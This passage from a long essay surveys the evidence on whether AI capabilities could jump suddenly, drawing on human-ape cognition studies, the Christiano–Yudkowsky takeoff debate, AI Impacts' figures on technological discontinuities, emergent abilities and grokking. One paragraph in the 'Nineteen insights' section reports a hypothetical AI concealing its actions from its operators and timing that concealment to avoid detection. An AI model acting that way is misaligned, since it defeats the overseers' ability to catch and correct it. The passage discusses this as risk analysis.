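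The remaining 40 percent went to a threshold in the value of culture. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability *p*, the skill passes through an average of 1/(1 − *p*) individuals before someone gets it wrong. That is 10 individuals at 90 percent, 20 at 95 percent and 100 at 99 percent. The same formula applies to a chain reaction. The threshold is sharper if each individual teaches more than one other. If each teaches two, a skill that pupils learn 45 percent of the time passes to an average of 0.9 pupils per teacher and dies out, while one they learn 55 percent of the time passes to 1.1 and spreads. So a small improvement in memory or attention could take a species from no lasting culture to a great deal of it, even if evolution had been selecting for culture throughout.

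A commenter objected that some skills are much easier to copy than others. A species might be able to pass on fishing long before it could pass on house-building, so its stock of skills would grow gradually. Ngo agreed that the threshold argument wasn't conclusive, but thought accurate copying matters more when skills build on one another. That seems right, since a species that loses one skill then also loses everything that depends on it.

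Ngo was more doubtful about the developers. AI researchers neglected neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book criticizing an early kind. He also suspected that nobody would have predicted the enormous value of cultural learning before seeing an example. And developers can't always train directly for what they want, so they may train a system on tasks that are easy to measure and hope that wider abilities follow, as happened with the language model GPT-3. Such training resembles evolution, which also produced abilities that it didn't directly reward.

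In the discussion that followed, the best answer to Ngo was that Christiano claimed developers have a different target from evolution, not that they are cleverer. Even clumsy selection for usefulness should produce useful systems sooner than a process that wasn't selecting for usefulness at all. I think that answer is enough for systems people can test easily, because whatever the training rewards, developers also try the finished system on real work and keep what works. Ngo's worry is more serious for abilities that nobody thinks to test, or that show their value only over months of independent work.

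### Toddlers and apes on the same tests

The exchange depends on how humans and chimpanzees differ. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, gave the same set of tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The physical tasks tested reasoning about space, quantities and causes, such as following a reward as it moves between cups. The social tasks tested copying, communicating and understanding what someone else is trying to do. If humans simply have more general intelligence, the children should have done better on both kinds.

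| Correct responses (percent) | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Inferring from a noise where a reward is | 85 | 61 | 56 |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23 | 74 | 38 |
| All social tasks | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Copying a solution someone has shown | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Pointing to get a hidden reward | 72 | 74 | 73 |

The children matched the chimpanzees on the physical tasks and did about twice as well on the social ones. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that humans evolved special skills for learning from others, and that children use them to acquire other skills.

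Two short tasks strongly affect these averages. On tasks about causes, children scored 65 percent and chimpanzees 66, but the children did better on three of the four tasks. Without the fourth, a stick task with a single trial, the children would have scored about 80 percent and the chimpanzees 63. Leaving out the copying task, which had only three trials, shrinks the gap in social scores from 38 percentage points to about 20. Children and chimpanzees could also succeed by guessing on most of the physical tasks but only a third of the social ones, which may have made the species look more alike on the physical tasks.

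Herrmann and colleagues recognise another possible explanation, that humans are better at reasoning about causes they can't see, such as other people's intentions or a hidden reward that rattles in a cup. The study also compared toddlers with apes that were mostly much older (the chimpanzees' average age was ten). It shows that humans don't start out ahead in everything, but it doesn't establish that an adult's lead in physical reasoning comes from culture, because a child's brain also keeps developing.

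Social skill alone is probably not enough to produce human intelligence. Herrmann and colleagues note that dogs do better than chimpanzees on social tasks and worse on physical ones. If a social ability separated humans from chimpanzees, it must have been added to a mind that was already good at other things.

### One missing ability

In comparative psychology, *Darwin's mistake* (Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli, 2008) comes closest to proposing a part of human cognition that other animals lack. Penn and colleagues argue that only humans can reason about relations between relations. A young child can see that a bird is to its nest as a dog is to its doghouse, although the animals and their homes look nothing alike. Penn and colleagues think many animals grasp relations they can perceive, such as which of two others is dominant, but can't separate the role in a relation from the individual that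 fills it.

Animals pass some tests that seem to require comparing relations. In one, an animal that sees a matching pair, AA, has to choose BB and not CD. Penn and colleagues reply that the animal could pass by judging how varied each display looks. In an experiment by Fagot and colleagues, two baboons and two people learned to match displays of 16 icons that were either all the same or all different. When the displays had only two icons, the people did about as well as before, but the baboons fell to chance when the icons were different. Entropy, a measure of variety, explains this pattern. Identical icons have zero entropy, while 16 different icons have 4 bits and two different icons have only 1 bit, so two different icons are harder to tell from identical ones.

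Such an ability could matter a great deal if language, science and understanding other minds all use it, as Penn and colleagues think they do. It would then be like a module that nearly every task needs. But Penn and colleagues call it necessary, not sufficient, since humans also have specialisations for language and for understanding others. In their view, giving a chimpanzee this one ability wouldn't make it a person. They also say it must have evolved largely in small steps, and that the gap between living species looks so wide because the species in between are extinct.

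Other psychologists dispute how much of the gap is inborn. Lupyan (2008), in *Taking symbols for granted?*, finds the evidence for a difference convincing but asks whether external symbols, such as words, are responsible. Gentner and Christie (2008) think that people have an inborn capacity for relations and a symbol system to express them, and that each strengthens the other. Wasserman (2008), in *On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds*, suggests that animals might reason about relations better with the right earlier experiences. Some evidence supports these views. Chimpanzees that have learned tokens for "same" and "different" do better at comparing relations, and so do young children who hear the words.

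### More of everything

Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024), in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, propose that humans have a greater information capacity, meaning the amount of information per unit of time that a mind can store and pass between its parts. They reject the search for a single special ability. Researchers have proposed language, imitation, relational reasoning and several others, which can't all be the one ability that sets humans apart.

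Their evidence includes large differences on simple tasks. Monkeys needed 3,508 trials to learn to pick the odd one out of three objects with 90 percent accuracy, chimpanzees needed 2,208, and children aged three to five needed an average of 203. In the card game where players turn over matching pairs, people can keep track of twelve cards, while chimpanzees and macaques struggle with fewer than four. A bonobo raised with language training understood the difference between putting water in the Coke and putting Coke in the water, so he had some grasp of word order. But he had trouble with longer requests, such as giving someone both the peas and the sweet potatoes.

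A gradual increase in capacity could produce a new kind of ability without adding a missing component. A learner who can hold only three items in mind may see A, B, A, but never the repetition in ABAB. In Cantlon and Piantadosi's model, a learner looks for a rule that is shorter than the sequence it describes. Sequences of fewer than four or five items usually have no such rule, so the learner can only memorise them. With slightly more memory, the learner can find patterns that extend to new cases.

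The biology fits reasonably well with the idea that human abilities come from a bigger brain. Human brains are larger across most regions of the cortex, and even the prefrontal cortex seems to differ from a chimpanzee's mainly in size. Penn and colleagues doubted that relational reasoning could be a by-product of a bigger brain. They cited LISA, a computer model of such reasoning, as evidence of how hard it was to give a neural network this ability. LISA is only one model, though, and Cantlon and Piantadosi point out that large neural networks have since done well at mathematics and programming without specially designed parts for each.

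Cantlon and Piantadosi's own evidence doesn't exclude a special ability either. Finding the odd one out requires judging which objects are the same, so an animal with weak relational reasoning would also learn it slowly. If the toddlers had more capacity than chimpanzees, they should also have done better on the physical tasks, and if they didn't, it's hard to see why they were so much better at copying. Cantlon and Piantadosi suggest that learning by watching takes more capacity because the learner can't set the pace. That may be true, but they acknowledge that capacity is difficult to measure directly, and the theory is hard to test until someone does.

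### Knowledge that outlasts individuals

*What Makes Us Smart?* (2023) argues that human brilliance comes from sharing information in communities and across generations, not from innate brainpower. No single person, for example, could build a moon rocket from scratch. Harvard Magazine's *What Makes Humans Smart?* (2023) describes the same idea in the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's work as a "cultural brain" that people draw on. The psychologists Michael Tomasello and Hannes Rakoczy even said that a child who grew up alone on a desert island would have cognitive skills not very different from an ape's. Penn and colleagues disagree, and nobody can test the claim by raising a child in isolation.

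If culture explains most of the difference between what humans and chimpanzees have achieved, the moon landing is a misleading measure of individual minds, because it compares a chimpanzee with a civilisation of billions of people who have writing. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky replies that communication wouldn't have been enough by itself, because chimpanzees that could transfer skills directly between their brains would probably still not understand linear algebra after a million years. Culture and individual ability multiply each other's effects, so neither accounts for a fixed share of the difference.

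Yudkowsky then asks whether another gain like the one from culture is possible. People may be only 1 percent of the way past the threshold, since they can't copy a whole skill from one brain to another as AI systems might. But going from no accumulated knowledge to a little could matter far more than going from a little to a lot. He answers that the printing press seems to have brought greater gains than writing or speech did, and that it would be strange if a species as young as ours had already crossed every important threshold. He is probably right that more gains are possible, but this doesn't show that they will be sudden.

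AI systems mostly don't have to cross the cultural threshold that humans crossed. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* argues that the human leap happened for reasons specific to evolution. Genes pass on almost nothing that an animal learns, so before culture each generation had to start again. Once people could learn from their predecessors, knowledge accumulated far faster than genes could change. Language models learn from human writing from the start, and developers can keep what one model has learned and build on it. The online material for Yudkowsky and Soares's book grants that, for this reason, language and science may not be thresholds for AI. It suggests that long-term memory or continuous learning might be thresholds instead. But human ancestors were never weak in either, so the human case gives no evidence about what happens when someone fixes those weaknesses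 in AI.

### What a single case can support

*Understanding Human Cognitive Uniqueness* (Laland and Seed, 2021) describes the subject as still poorly understood, and later studies haven't settled it. A relational ability, a larger capacity and better social learning would each explain much of the evidence, and they could easily have reinforced one another. Which explanation is right matters for AI, because a single missing ability would support the missing-gear argument, a larger capacity would suggest that thresholds can appear as systems grow, and social learning would suggest that much of the leap happened outside individual brains, through culture.

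The timing is evidence against a jump in the brain itself. If brains grew fourfold over five million years, with 25 years to a generation, they grew by less than a thousandth of a percent per generation on average. Most of the technological gap between people and chimpanzees opened in the last few thousand years, long after brains had reached roughly their present size. Human history therefore looks more like Garfinkel's explosive aftermath than his sudden emergence.

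There is also only one case, and it isn't random, because only a species that crossed the threshold can write about it. We can therefore infer little from it about how easily a species crosses. The case does show that a smooth series of improvements can end in an enormous difference in what a species achieves, without a hundredfold increase in hardware, so smooth progress in one measure of AI is not a good reason for reassurance. The human case is only weak evidence that adding one more component to an AI system would produce a sudden jump, because developers select for usefulness, their systems start with human culture, and no one has identified a component that produced such a jump in apes.

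## Whether a slightly worse technology does slightly less

Christiano's reply to the chimpanzee argument assumes that progress is gradual on whatever people are trying hard to improve. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) extends this into a general argument about powerful AI. It's easier to work out how to build a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself, so someone will usually build the worse version first. An AI slightly worse than an incredibly intelligent one would also have nearly the same effects, with economic growth almost as fast and military power almost as great. So by the time very powerful AI arrives, less powerful AI should already have transformed the world.

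He also argues from how investors behave. If a company can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, someone could have raised half as much six months earlier to train one that would merely transform the economy, and would have made enormous profits for those six months. By the same reasoning, an AI that is mediocre at improving AI should come before one that is excellent at it.

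*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes Christiano's essay as revisiting some of Hanson's old arguments and adding new ones. But Christiano needs to assume less than Hanson did, because his argument works even if intelligence doesn't consist of many modules or a vast amount of content. He needs only to assume that people build nearly-as-good systems some years before a given system, and that those earlier systems do nearly as much.

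### A test based on world output

AI Impacts describes an AI takeoff as the change from a small influence on the world to an overwhelming one. Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries and fast if it lasts minutes to days. Christiano instead called it slow if world output doubles over some four-year interval that ends before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. He also expects an eight-year doubling before a two-year one.

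Christiano's "slow" takeoff would still be extremely fast by ordinary standards. For world output to double in four years, it must grow by 19 percent a year. It now grows by roughly 3 percent a year, so it takes more than twenty years to double.

The discussion of *A slow takeoff might still look fast* includes a calculation showing why output might double over four years before it first doubles within one. Suppose AI can fully replace human workers, so total output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. Total output first doubles within a year when AI output goes from 100 to 300 percent of human output, which takes the total from 2 to 4 if human output is 1. Four years before that, AI output was only about 1 percent of human output, so the total almost doubled over those four years, from just over 1 to 2. Ordinary growth in human output would take it past double.

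The result changes if AI output grows tenfold each year. The first one-year doubling of total output then starts when AI output is an eighth of human output. Apart from ordinary growth, the total has risen by an eighth over the previous four years, so this counts as a fast takeoff, even though AI output grew along a smooth exponential curve. The test measures how quickly AI's economic effect grows, not whether any capability jumps.

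World output might also not reflect a large change in capability. Yudkowsky expects regulation and slow institutions to stop AI from adding much to output, perhaps right up to the point where an AI destroys civilisation. For example, designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day makes little difference if approval takes years. If he is right, the output test would give no warning in time. Christiano accepted that the two views might lead to few different predictions in advance, but said that in that case Yudkowsky couldn't claim events had been proving him right.

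### Nineteen insights out of twenty

In his 2021 comments on the essay, Yudkowsky objected that similar technology doesn't imply similar ability. An earlier AI may have 19 of the 20 critical insights behind a later one but not 95 percent of its intelligence. If the 19 insights need the twentieth to work together, the earlier system may be almost useless, like Goertzel and Wigmore's system with eight of its ten components.

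Similar ability doesn't imply similar effects either. One of Yudkowsky's examples is an AI hiding its actions from its operators. If it can conceal each action with 95 percent reliability, it will get through a hundred actions unnoticed only 0.6 percent of the time. With 99.99 percent reliability, it will succeed 99 percent of the time. An AI that predicts it would probably get caught may not try at all, so its operators would see nothing unusual until a slightly better system acted.

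Yudkowsky's third point is that AI improving AI could have a threshold like that of a chain reaction. He grants that a historian can always find some quantity that changed smoothly. For example, an hour before the first nuclear pile (an early reactor) could sustain a chain reaction, there was a pile that almost could. But Christiano's argument depends on the slightly worse version coming years earlier, and an hour is too short for anyone to profit from it or prepare.

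Christiano answered that he had no strong view about how much technology the earlier systems would share with the later ones. He claims that whatever a dangerous AI can do, earlier systems could do practically the same thing, only less well. If one AI could improve itself to superintelligence in a day, an AI from several years earlier should have been able to do it in a month.

Yudkowsky's objection about components is compatible with Christiano's claim about performance, because performance can rise gradually even if a system with only nine of its ten components is nearly worthless. Christiano's claim fails if every team is unable to build the same component and no design without it performs nearly as well.

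Christiano also agrees that individual projects often improve in jumps, for instance when a team's system barely works until someone adopts a known training trick. He doesn't expect this of the world's best systems, because their developers have already made the easy improvements. Yudkowsky thinks the decisive system could come from an unusual area of AI research, where someone spends a billion dollars before anyone else has spent a hundred million. So they disagree partly about whether such an area could stay neglected while companies spend heavily on everything around it.

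### Aeroplanes, reactors, Go and Bitcoin

In his essay, Christiano asked for historical examples of a key insight producing a jump. Yudkowsky offered several, including the Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903. He pointed out that their earlier prototypes didn't fly under power at all, rather than flying 80 percent slower.

The first aeroplane had little practical effect, though. As Grace (2020) explains in *Discontinuous progress in history*, the Wright Flyer's top speed was about 30 miles per hour, and early planes travelled only hundreds of feet. If the Flyer could have crossed the Atlantic at that speed in 1903, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend in ship speeds. No plane crossed the ocean without stopping until 1919. By then planes were about four times as fast as the best liners, so the record for crossing speed jumped by an amount that would have taken centuries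 at the past rate of progress. Speed and range had both been improving for sixteen years, but the gains in speed didn't count toward the Atlantic record until planes had enough range.

Aircraft speed improved fairly steadily. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, substantially updated in 2020) found only one jump in airspeed records between 1903 and 1976 that exceeded ten years of progress at the previous rate. Soares has suggested that Yudkowsky and Christiano place AI at different points in this history. On his account, Yudkowsky thinks AI's equivalent of the first flight is still to come, while Christiano thinks it happened in 2012 with AlexNet, a neural network that greatly improved image recognition, and that what remains is the long development into a mature industry. AI Impacts found that AlexNet was less than ten years ahead of the trend in error rates, though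 only two years of earlier competition results were available for comparison.

The nuclear pile is a better example of a sharp threshold, but crossing that threshold didn't immediately produce a bomb or a useful power station. The first pile crossed it in December 1942, and the first bomb test came in July 1945, after the United States had built an industry to produce uranium and plutonium.

DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, had an immediate effect within its field. Yudkowsky notes that it broke the trend in playing strength even though most of its ingredients were already familiar. Christiano thinks the jump amounted to only a few years of progress and happened because a large laboratory entered a field where one programmer could build a leading program. He doesn't expect a similar jump in an industry that has already invested trillions of dollars.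 His explanation is plausible, but nobody in the debate had measured the jump carefully. Nuño Sempere's *Discontinuous progress in technological trends* quotes an AI Impacts list of research projects that includes Go progress, adjusted for computer hardware, as a particularly important case to check.

Yudkowsky's commercial example is Bitcoin, because no cryptocurrency from the year before had 95 percent of Bitcoin's ideas and 10 percent of its transactions. But people want to use the currency that others already use, so one product can take nearly the whole market even if a rival is almost as good. A precursor's market share is therefore a poor measure of what it could do. Bitcoin also took many years to grow from almost nothing to a value of around a trillion dollars.

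Firearms are a counterexample. AI Impacts found that breech-loading rifles, which soldiers load from the rear of the barrel, brought no jump in firing rate, though they seem like an invention that should have. Other guns could already fire about as fast, so a slightly worse version had come first on this measure. The rifles may have brought a jump on some other measure.

In three of Yudkowsky's four cases, the first working version did little by itself, which favours Christiano on effects even where Yudkowsky is right about ingredients. Yudkowsky's best reply is that AI could spread and grow much faster than those technologies did. Once one system works, its developers could make it a hundred times larger by adding a hundred times as many chips, without first building the equivalent of a plutonium industry. AI Impacts argues that easy copying can enlarge an existing jump but can't create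 one. For example, a new audio player can run on millions of machines at once, but most of them already have one that is only slightly worse. This argument holds as long as the new AI replaces something nearly as good, which Yudkowsky doubts.

### Ten large jumps

A few famous inventions can't show how often technologies jump, so AI Impacts drew on its own knowledge, online searches and suggestions from the public to find possible jumps. Discover reported that AI Impacts offered $50 to $500 for strong examples. The researchers chose measures with usable historical data and measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. They also judged whether each jump was robust, meaning clearly outside any plausible continuation of the earlier trend.

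They studied 38 trends in 21 areas. Twenty of the trends had at least one jump worth ten years or more, and there were 88 such jumps in total. Thirty-nine were worth at least a century, but only 14 of those were also robust. They came from ten events, since a single event can affect several trends:

| Event | Measure that jumped | Years of past progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | Height of the tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
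| *Great Eastern* steamship | Ship size | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun | Altitude | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed of a military load across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | Length of a bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons | Explosive energy per unit of weight | About 7,000 |
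| First intercontinental missile | Speed of a military load across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| A new ceramic superconductor | Highest working temperature | 140 |

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 percent, had at least one large and robust jump. This is roughly an upper limit for technology in general, because the researchers picked trends they thought might have jumped. On average, such jumps accounted for 14 percent of the progress in a trend, but a given trend had about a 0.1 percent chance of one in any year. Grace concluded that large jumps were more common than she had thought, though still not very common. Much of the data is unreliable, but she would be surprised if further work added or removed more than three events from the list.

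Some of these jumps had disappointing results. The *Great Eastern* was about five times as heavy as any earlier ship, but it never filled its cargo holds and ran at a loss for years. The first transatlantic telegraph worked for about a month and took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. The Paris Gun, which Germany used in the First World War, could fire a shell 25 miles into the air but was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city. People could perhaps have built such a gun earlier but had no reason to.

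AI Impacts distinguishes desirable features of a product, such as the size of a ship, from measures closer to its main purpose, such as how much cotton one worker can clean in a day. The 16 trends in product features averaged 4.6 jumps, while the other 22 averaged 0.7. Six trends in product performance had only two jumps in total, and neither was large.

The difference only weakly supports Christiano's view that progress is smoother on what developers are really trying to achieve, because at least half of the jumps in product features came from ship size and building height, and six performance trends is a small sample. Grace leaves whether focused effort makes a trend smoother to future research. She also asks whether technologies with more parts progress more smoothly. That comparison would be the most relevant to a mind with many components, but AI Impacts hadn't tested it. She notes that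 the eight trends closest to basic physics, where one might expect fewer parts, were not especially jumpy.

Other jumps happened when a fast-improving technology passed a threshold on a second measure. An intercontinental missile follows an unpowered arc for most of its flight, so it must travel at about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic. Planes in the 1950s were far slower, so the first missile with enough range had to break the speed record by a huge margin, even if rockets had improved a little every year. Someone who followed rocket speeds could have predicted this jump, just as someone who tested Bostrom's general reasoner separately could have predicted when it would take over.

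Jumps also tended to come with lasting changes in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the 38 trends changed pace sharply at least once, and in 14 of them such a change coincided with a jump. For example, the highest temperature at which a material could superconduct had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year, then began rising by 5.7. Grace treats this as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds up, a sudden advance in AI would be a reason to expect faster progress afterwards, whether or not the advance had completed anything.

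### A broader sample

AI Impacts went looking for jumps, so its figures can't show how common they are in an ordinary technology. Sempere's *A prior for technological discontinuities* tries to estimate this from 50 technologies in a Wikipedia list of histories, which ranges from aviation to candle making. He read about each one and concluded that 19 had jumped at some point, 13 might have, and 18 probably hadn't. He called 12 of the jumps big. That is 24 percent of the 50 technologies, much higher than the 5 percent that some people in the debate had used as a starting estimate for AI.

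The figure depends heavily on Sempere's judgment, and he admits that someone interested in jumps may see too many of them. One of his 12 is the MOSFET, the kind of transistor that made modern chips possible, but the amount of computing people could buy for a dollar grew at almost the same rate before and after its invention in 1959. But he also thinks that by requiring a clear earlier trend, AI Impacts excludes real jumps with poor data, such as the fall in book prices after Gutenberg's printing press.

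Sempere rated 12 of the 50 technologies as having big jumps. If a third of those jumps met AI Impacts' stricter standard, about 4 of the 50 technologies, or 8 percent, would have had such a jump. A commenter who had worked on AI Impacts' investigation offered a rough check. AI Impacts had studied seven of the 12 and found large, robust jumps in three. Applying that proportion to all 12 gives about five, or 10 percent of the 50. The two estimates are fairly close, although the second rests on only seven cases.

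Even the 10 percent figure is for a jump at any point in a technology's history, while the missing-gear argument needs a jump at one particular point, when AI reaches human level. Sempere estimates that the chance of a jump is generally about 0.1 percent a year, or 2 percent over twenty years. He raises this for AI, giving a 30 percent chance that the field ever has a large, robust jump and, if it's that kind of field, a 2 percent chance each year, which comes to about 10 percent over twenty years. He says the adjustment for AI isn't principled and that he might change it substantially after more thought.

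Measuring jumps in years of past progress can also make an enormous change look small when a field is moving fast. Another commenter estimated that a secret AI effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project would cost about a trillion dollars, or ten thousand times as much as the largest AI projects of the time. The computing power behind leading AI systems was growing so quickly that such a project would have been slightly less than four years ahead of the trend, which is too little to count as even a moderate jump by AI Impacts' standard.

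A third commenter thought the distinction was almost useless for judging AI risk, because with enough hindsight a researcher can make any development look continuous. He suggested asking instead whether the effects were sudden for large groups of people and their leaders. European ships may have improved steadily, but their arrival still surprised the Aztecs. This is a good objection to relying on a smooth graph for warning. The graph is still relevant to the missing-gear argument, though, because the Aztecs were surprised by ships whose earlier versions they hadn't seen, not by the sudden addition of a last component.

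### Measures that start at zero

AI Impacts set aside measures that rise above zero for the first time. This matters a great deal here because Yudkowsky's best examples are of that kind. Powered flight and self-sustaining nuclear reactions both went from impossible to possible.

New technologies can also start high on some measures. The first aeroplane was about 40 feet wide, and nobody had to build microscopic ones first. AI Impacts considers whether AGI might start high on a measure that matters. AGI would be very new, and a fully developed one would have such large effects that even the first might be impressive. A half-finished AGI may also be useless, as half a word processor is to a writer.

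AI Impacts doubts this, since it expects any important new technology to affect a broader measure too. The Wright Flyer counts as an ordinary case by this test, because it started a new measure without breaking the trend in how fast people could travel. Nuclear weapons don't, because they caused an enormous jump in explosive power. But we can only tell the two kinds of case apart this way after the fact, so we can't use the broader measure to predict which kind AGI will be.

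Human beings are much less intelligent than an ideal AGI might be, and they still function. This is good evidence that an incomplete or mediocre general mind is possible. It doesn't show that AI developers will build one first, since their methods may lead them past it quickly.

### When a threshold is worth crossing

AI Impacts imagined a gun that becomes a hundred times more useful at 500 metres per second, and used the example to argue that heavy investment offsets most of the gain from crossing a threshold. A numerical version of the example shows how this could happen.

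Suppose an ordinary gun costs one unit of money and gives one unit of benefit. A fast gun gives 100 units of benefit but would at first cost 400 to make. If that cost falls by 20 percent a year, it reaches 84 in the seventh year, and manufacturers start selling fast guns. Buyers then get 1.19 units of benefit for each unit they spend, slightly more than the one unit they got from ordinary guns. A year later the cost is 67 and they get 1.49. Bullet speed jumps when fast guns go on sale, while value for money starts growing by 25 percent a year.

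The result depends on the cost falling gradually. If an unexpected discovery cut the cost from 400 to 5 in a single year, buyers would get 20 units of benefit per unit spent, because nobody could have used up the gain by investing earlier.

Nuclear weapons are the best real-world test of this argument. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from roughly 0.5 to 2 times the power of TNT by weight. The first nuclear weapons reached about 4,500 times. Yet AI Impacts found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar, though its cost estimates are very uncertain. The Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, presumably far more than anyone had spent on explosives research before. The argument predicts this combination of a very large technical jump and a very large cost.

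But the costs didn't rise to meet the benefits in the way the argument describes. According to Grace, a nuclear weapon was already well worth a very large effort by the time scientists seem to have realised it was possible. There had been no long period in which governments knew about the threshold and waited for the cost to fall. If uranium and plutonium had been much easier to produce, the same discovery could have brought a sudden jump in value for money as well. Cost per unit of explosive power also leaves out the advantage of being the only country with such a weapon. So the case fits the argument's prediction but gives little support to the mechanism behind it.

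People also disagree about how sudden nuclear weapons were. *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* argues that the physics of chain reactions doesn't fully explain the suddenness, because expanding the production of uranium and plutonium was part of the technological progress. A critic replies that anyone can make a jump disappear by choosing a convenient measure and period. Expanding production took only a few years, which is very little next to a jump of about 7,000 years. It explains why the bomb needed a large government project, but it doesn't make the bomb part of the old trend in explosives.

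The bomb also raises doubts about using historical averages at all. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, imagined someone in 1800 learning that a new kind of physics would one day produce bombs able to destroy cities. That person could learn almost nothing about the bombs' power from records of ship and building sizes. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that such records still give a reasonable first estimate, which one should revise after learning that new physics is involved. He saw no equivalent reason to revise the estimate for AI, because he expected human-level systems to be a continuation of existing ones. If general intelligence instead depends on a principle that existing systems don't use, the history of bridges and steamships is a poor guide to what happens when someone finds that principle.

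## Whether abilities appear suddenly in trained networks

Researchers can train the same neural network many times and change one thing each time, whereas they can't rerun the history of aviation with a slightly worse engine. They usually vary the number of weights, the amount of training data or the computing power, which tends to grow with the other two. They can also track a single network's progress by testing copies saved during training, called checkpoints.

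The results depend heavily on what researchers measure. A language model's loss is its average error in predicting the next token, and it falls smoothly as models grow. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) report in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* that this pattern has held over a more than ten-millionfold increase in scale. Scores on particular tasks are much less regular.

### The claim of emergent abilities and the reply

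Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. They collected dozens of examples from the language models of the time. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, GPT-3 models scored close to zero at smaller sizes, then rose sharply at 13 billion weights. Scores for Google's LaMDA rose at 68 billion. On MMLU, models with about 10 billion weights or fewer did no better than guessing, while some with 70 to 280 billion did much better. Some techniques also helped only large models. For example, asking a model to write out its reasoning beat ordinary prompting only at around 100 billion weights and above.

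Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that many of these jumps come from the scoring. Arithmetic tests usually give a point only if the whole answer is right. If an answer has ten tokens and the model gets each right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*¹⁰.

| Accuracy per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that all ten are right |
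|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 90% |

Between the first row and the last, per-token accuracy rises by less than a quarter, but the model goes from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding. Small tests exaggerate the effect, because a model with a per-token accuracy of 0.5 gets about one answer in a thousand completely right and will probably score zero on a test of a hundred questions.

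Schaeffer and colleagues admit that the errors aren't really independent, but the formula matched their results. They rescored four GPT-3 models' answers to multiplication and addition problems by how many tokens were wrong, and performance then improved smoothly with model size instead of jumping. When they kept the strict scoring but used many more questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. They also found that more than 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, appeared under two all-or-nothing measures. That percentage would be weaker evidence if those were also the most commonly used measures.

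Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation. On six of their tasks, the loss improved among small models that still scored no better than chance. But they thought strict scoring could be only part of the explanation, because abilities also emerged on many classification tasks, where the model only has to choose the right label. They also couldn't use the improving loss to predict the model size at which a score would start to rise.

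### When only a complete answer is useful

All-or-nothing scoring is appropriate for many tasks. A bank transfer with nine correct digits out of ten in the account number goes to the wrong person, and a program with one wrong symbol may not run. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, point out that the measure people care about in practice may be discontinuous. In such cases the jump in usefulness is real, even though someone who tracked the accuracy per token could have predicted it.

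The reply also has less bearing on cognitive synergy than it might seem. Stanford HAI quotes Schaeffer as saying there is no evidence that in bigger models "the whole is greater than the sum of its parts". But the formula *p*¹⁰ is a product because every token must be right for the answer to count. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore explain the steep curves by saying that success depends strongly on every part and that all the parts improve gradually at once. That supports smooth progress much more than it supports the idea that a system missing some parts would still partly work.

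Some jumps still appear when the measure is changed. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports tests of checkpoints on MMLU and a similar Chinese exam, scored by accuracy and by two continuous measures based on the probability the model gave to each answer. Scores on all three measures stayed flat until the model's loss fell below a certain level, then began to improve. Snell and colleagues found the same on MMLU and on a test of common sense. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) suggests that a claim of emergence is stronger if it also holds for other prompts and other subsets of the questions, and if someone can identify the mechanism responsible. Researchers have made the most progress in finding such mechanisms through experiments on small networks.

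### Grokking

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small networks on artificial problems. They found that a network could learn all its training examples and still do no better than chance on new ones. After much more training, it could get the new ones all right. They called this delayed generalisation grokking, and it looked like a sudden discovery.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what happens inside such a network. They trained one to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113, using 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all of these right, but its accuracy on the other pairs stayed low until about 10,000 passes through the training data, then rose to nearly 100 percent.

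The network had learned to add by rotation. It turns each number *a* into an angle, 2π*ka*/113, for a few whole numbers *k*, and represents the angle by its sine and cosine. It then combines the angles *x* and *y* of the two numbers using the identity

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

and a similar one for the sine. Finally, it gives each possible answer *c* a score of cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113), which is 1 if *c* is correct. With a single *k*, some wrong answer would score 0.998, which is almost as high. The network adds up the scores for five different values of *k*, and only the correct answer gets the maximum from all five. When Nanda and colleagues removed the five corresponding frequencies from the network, its performance fell to chance. When they removed all the others instead, it improved slightly.

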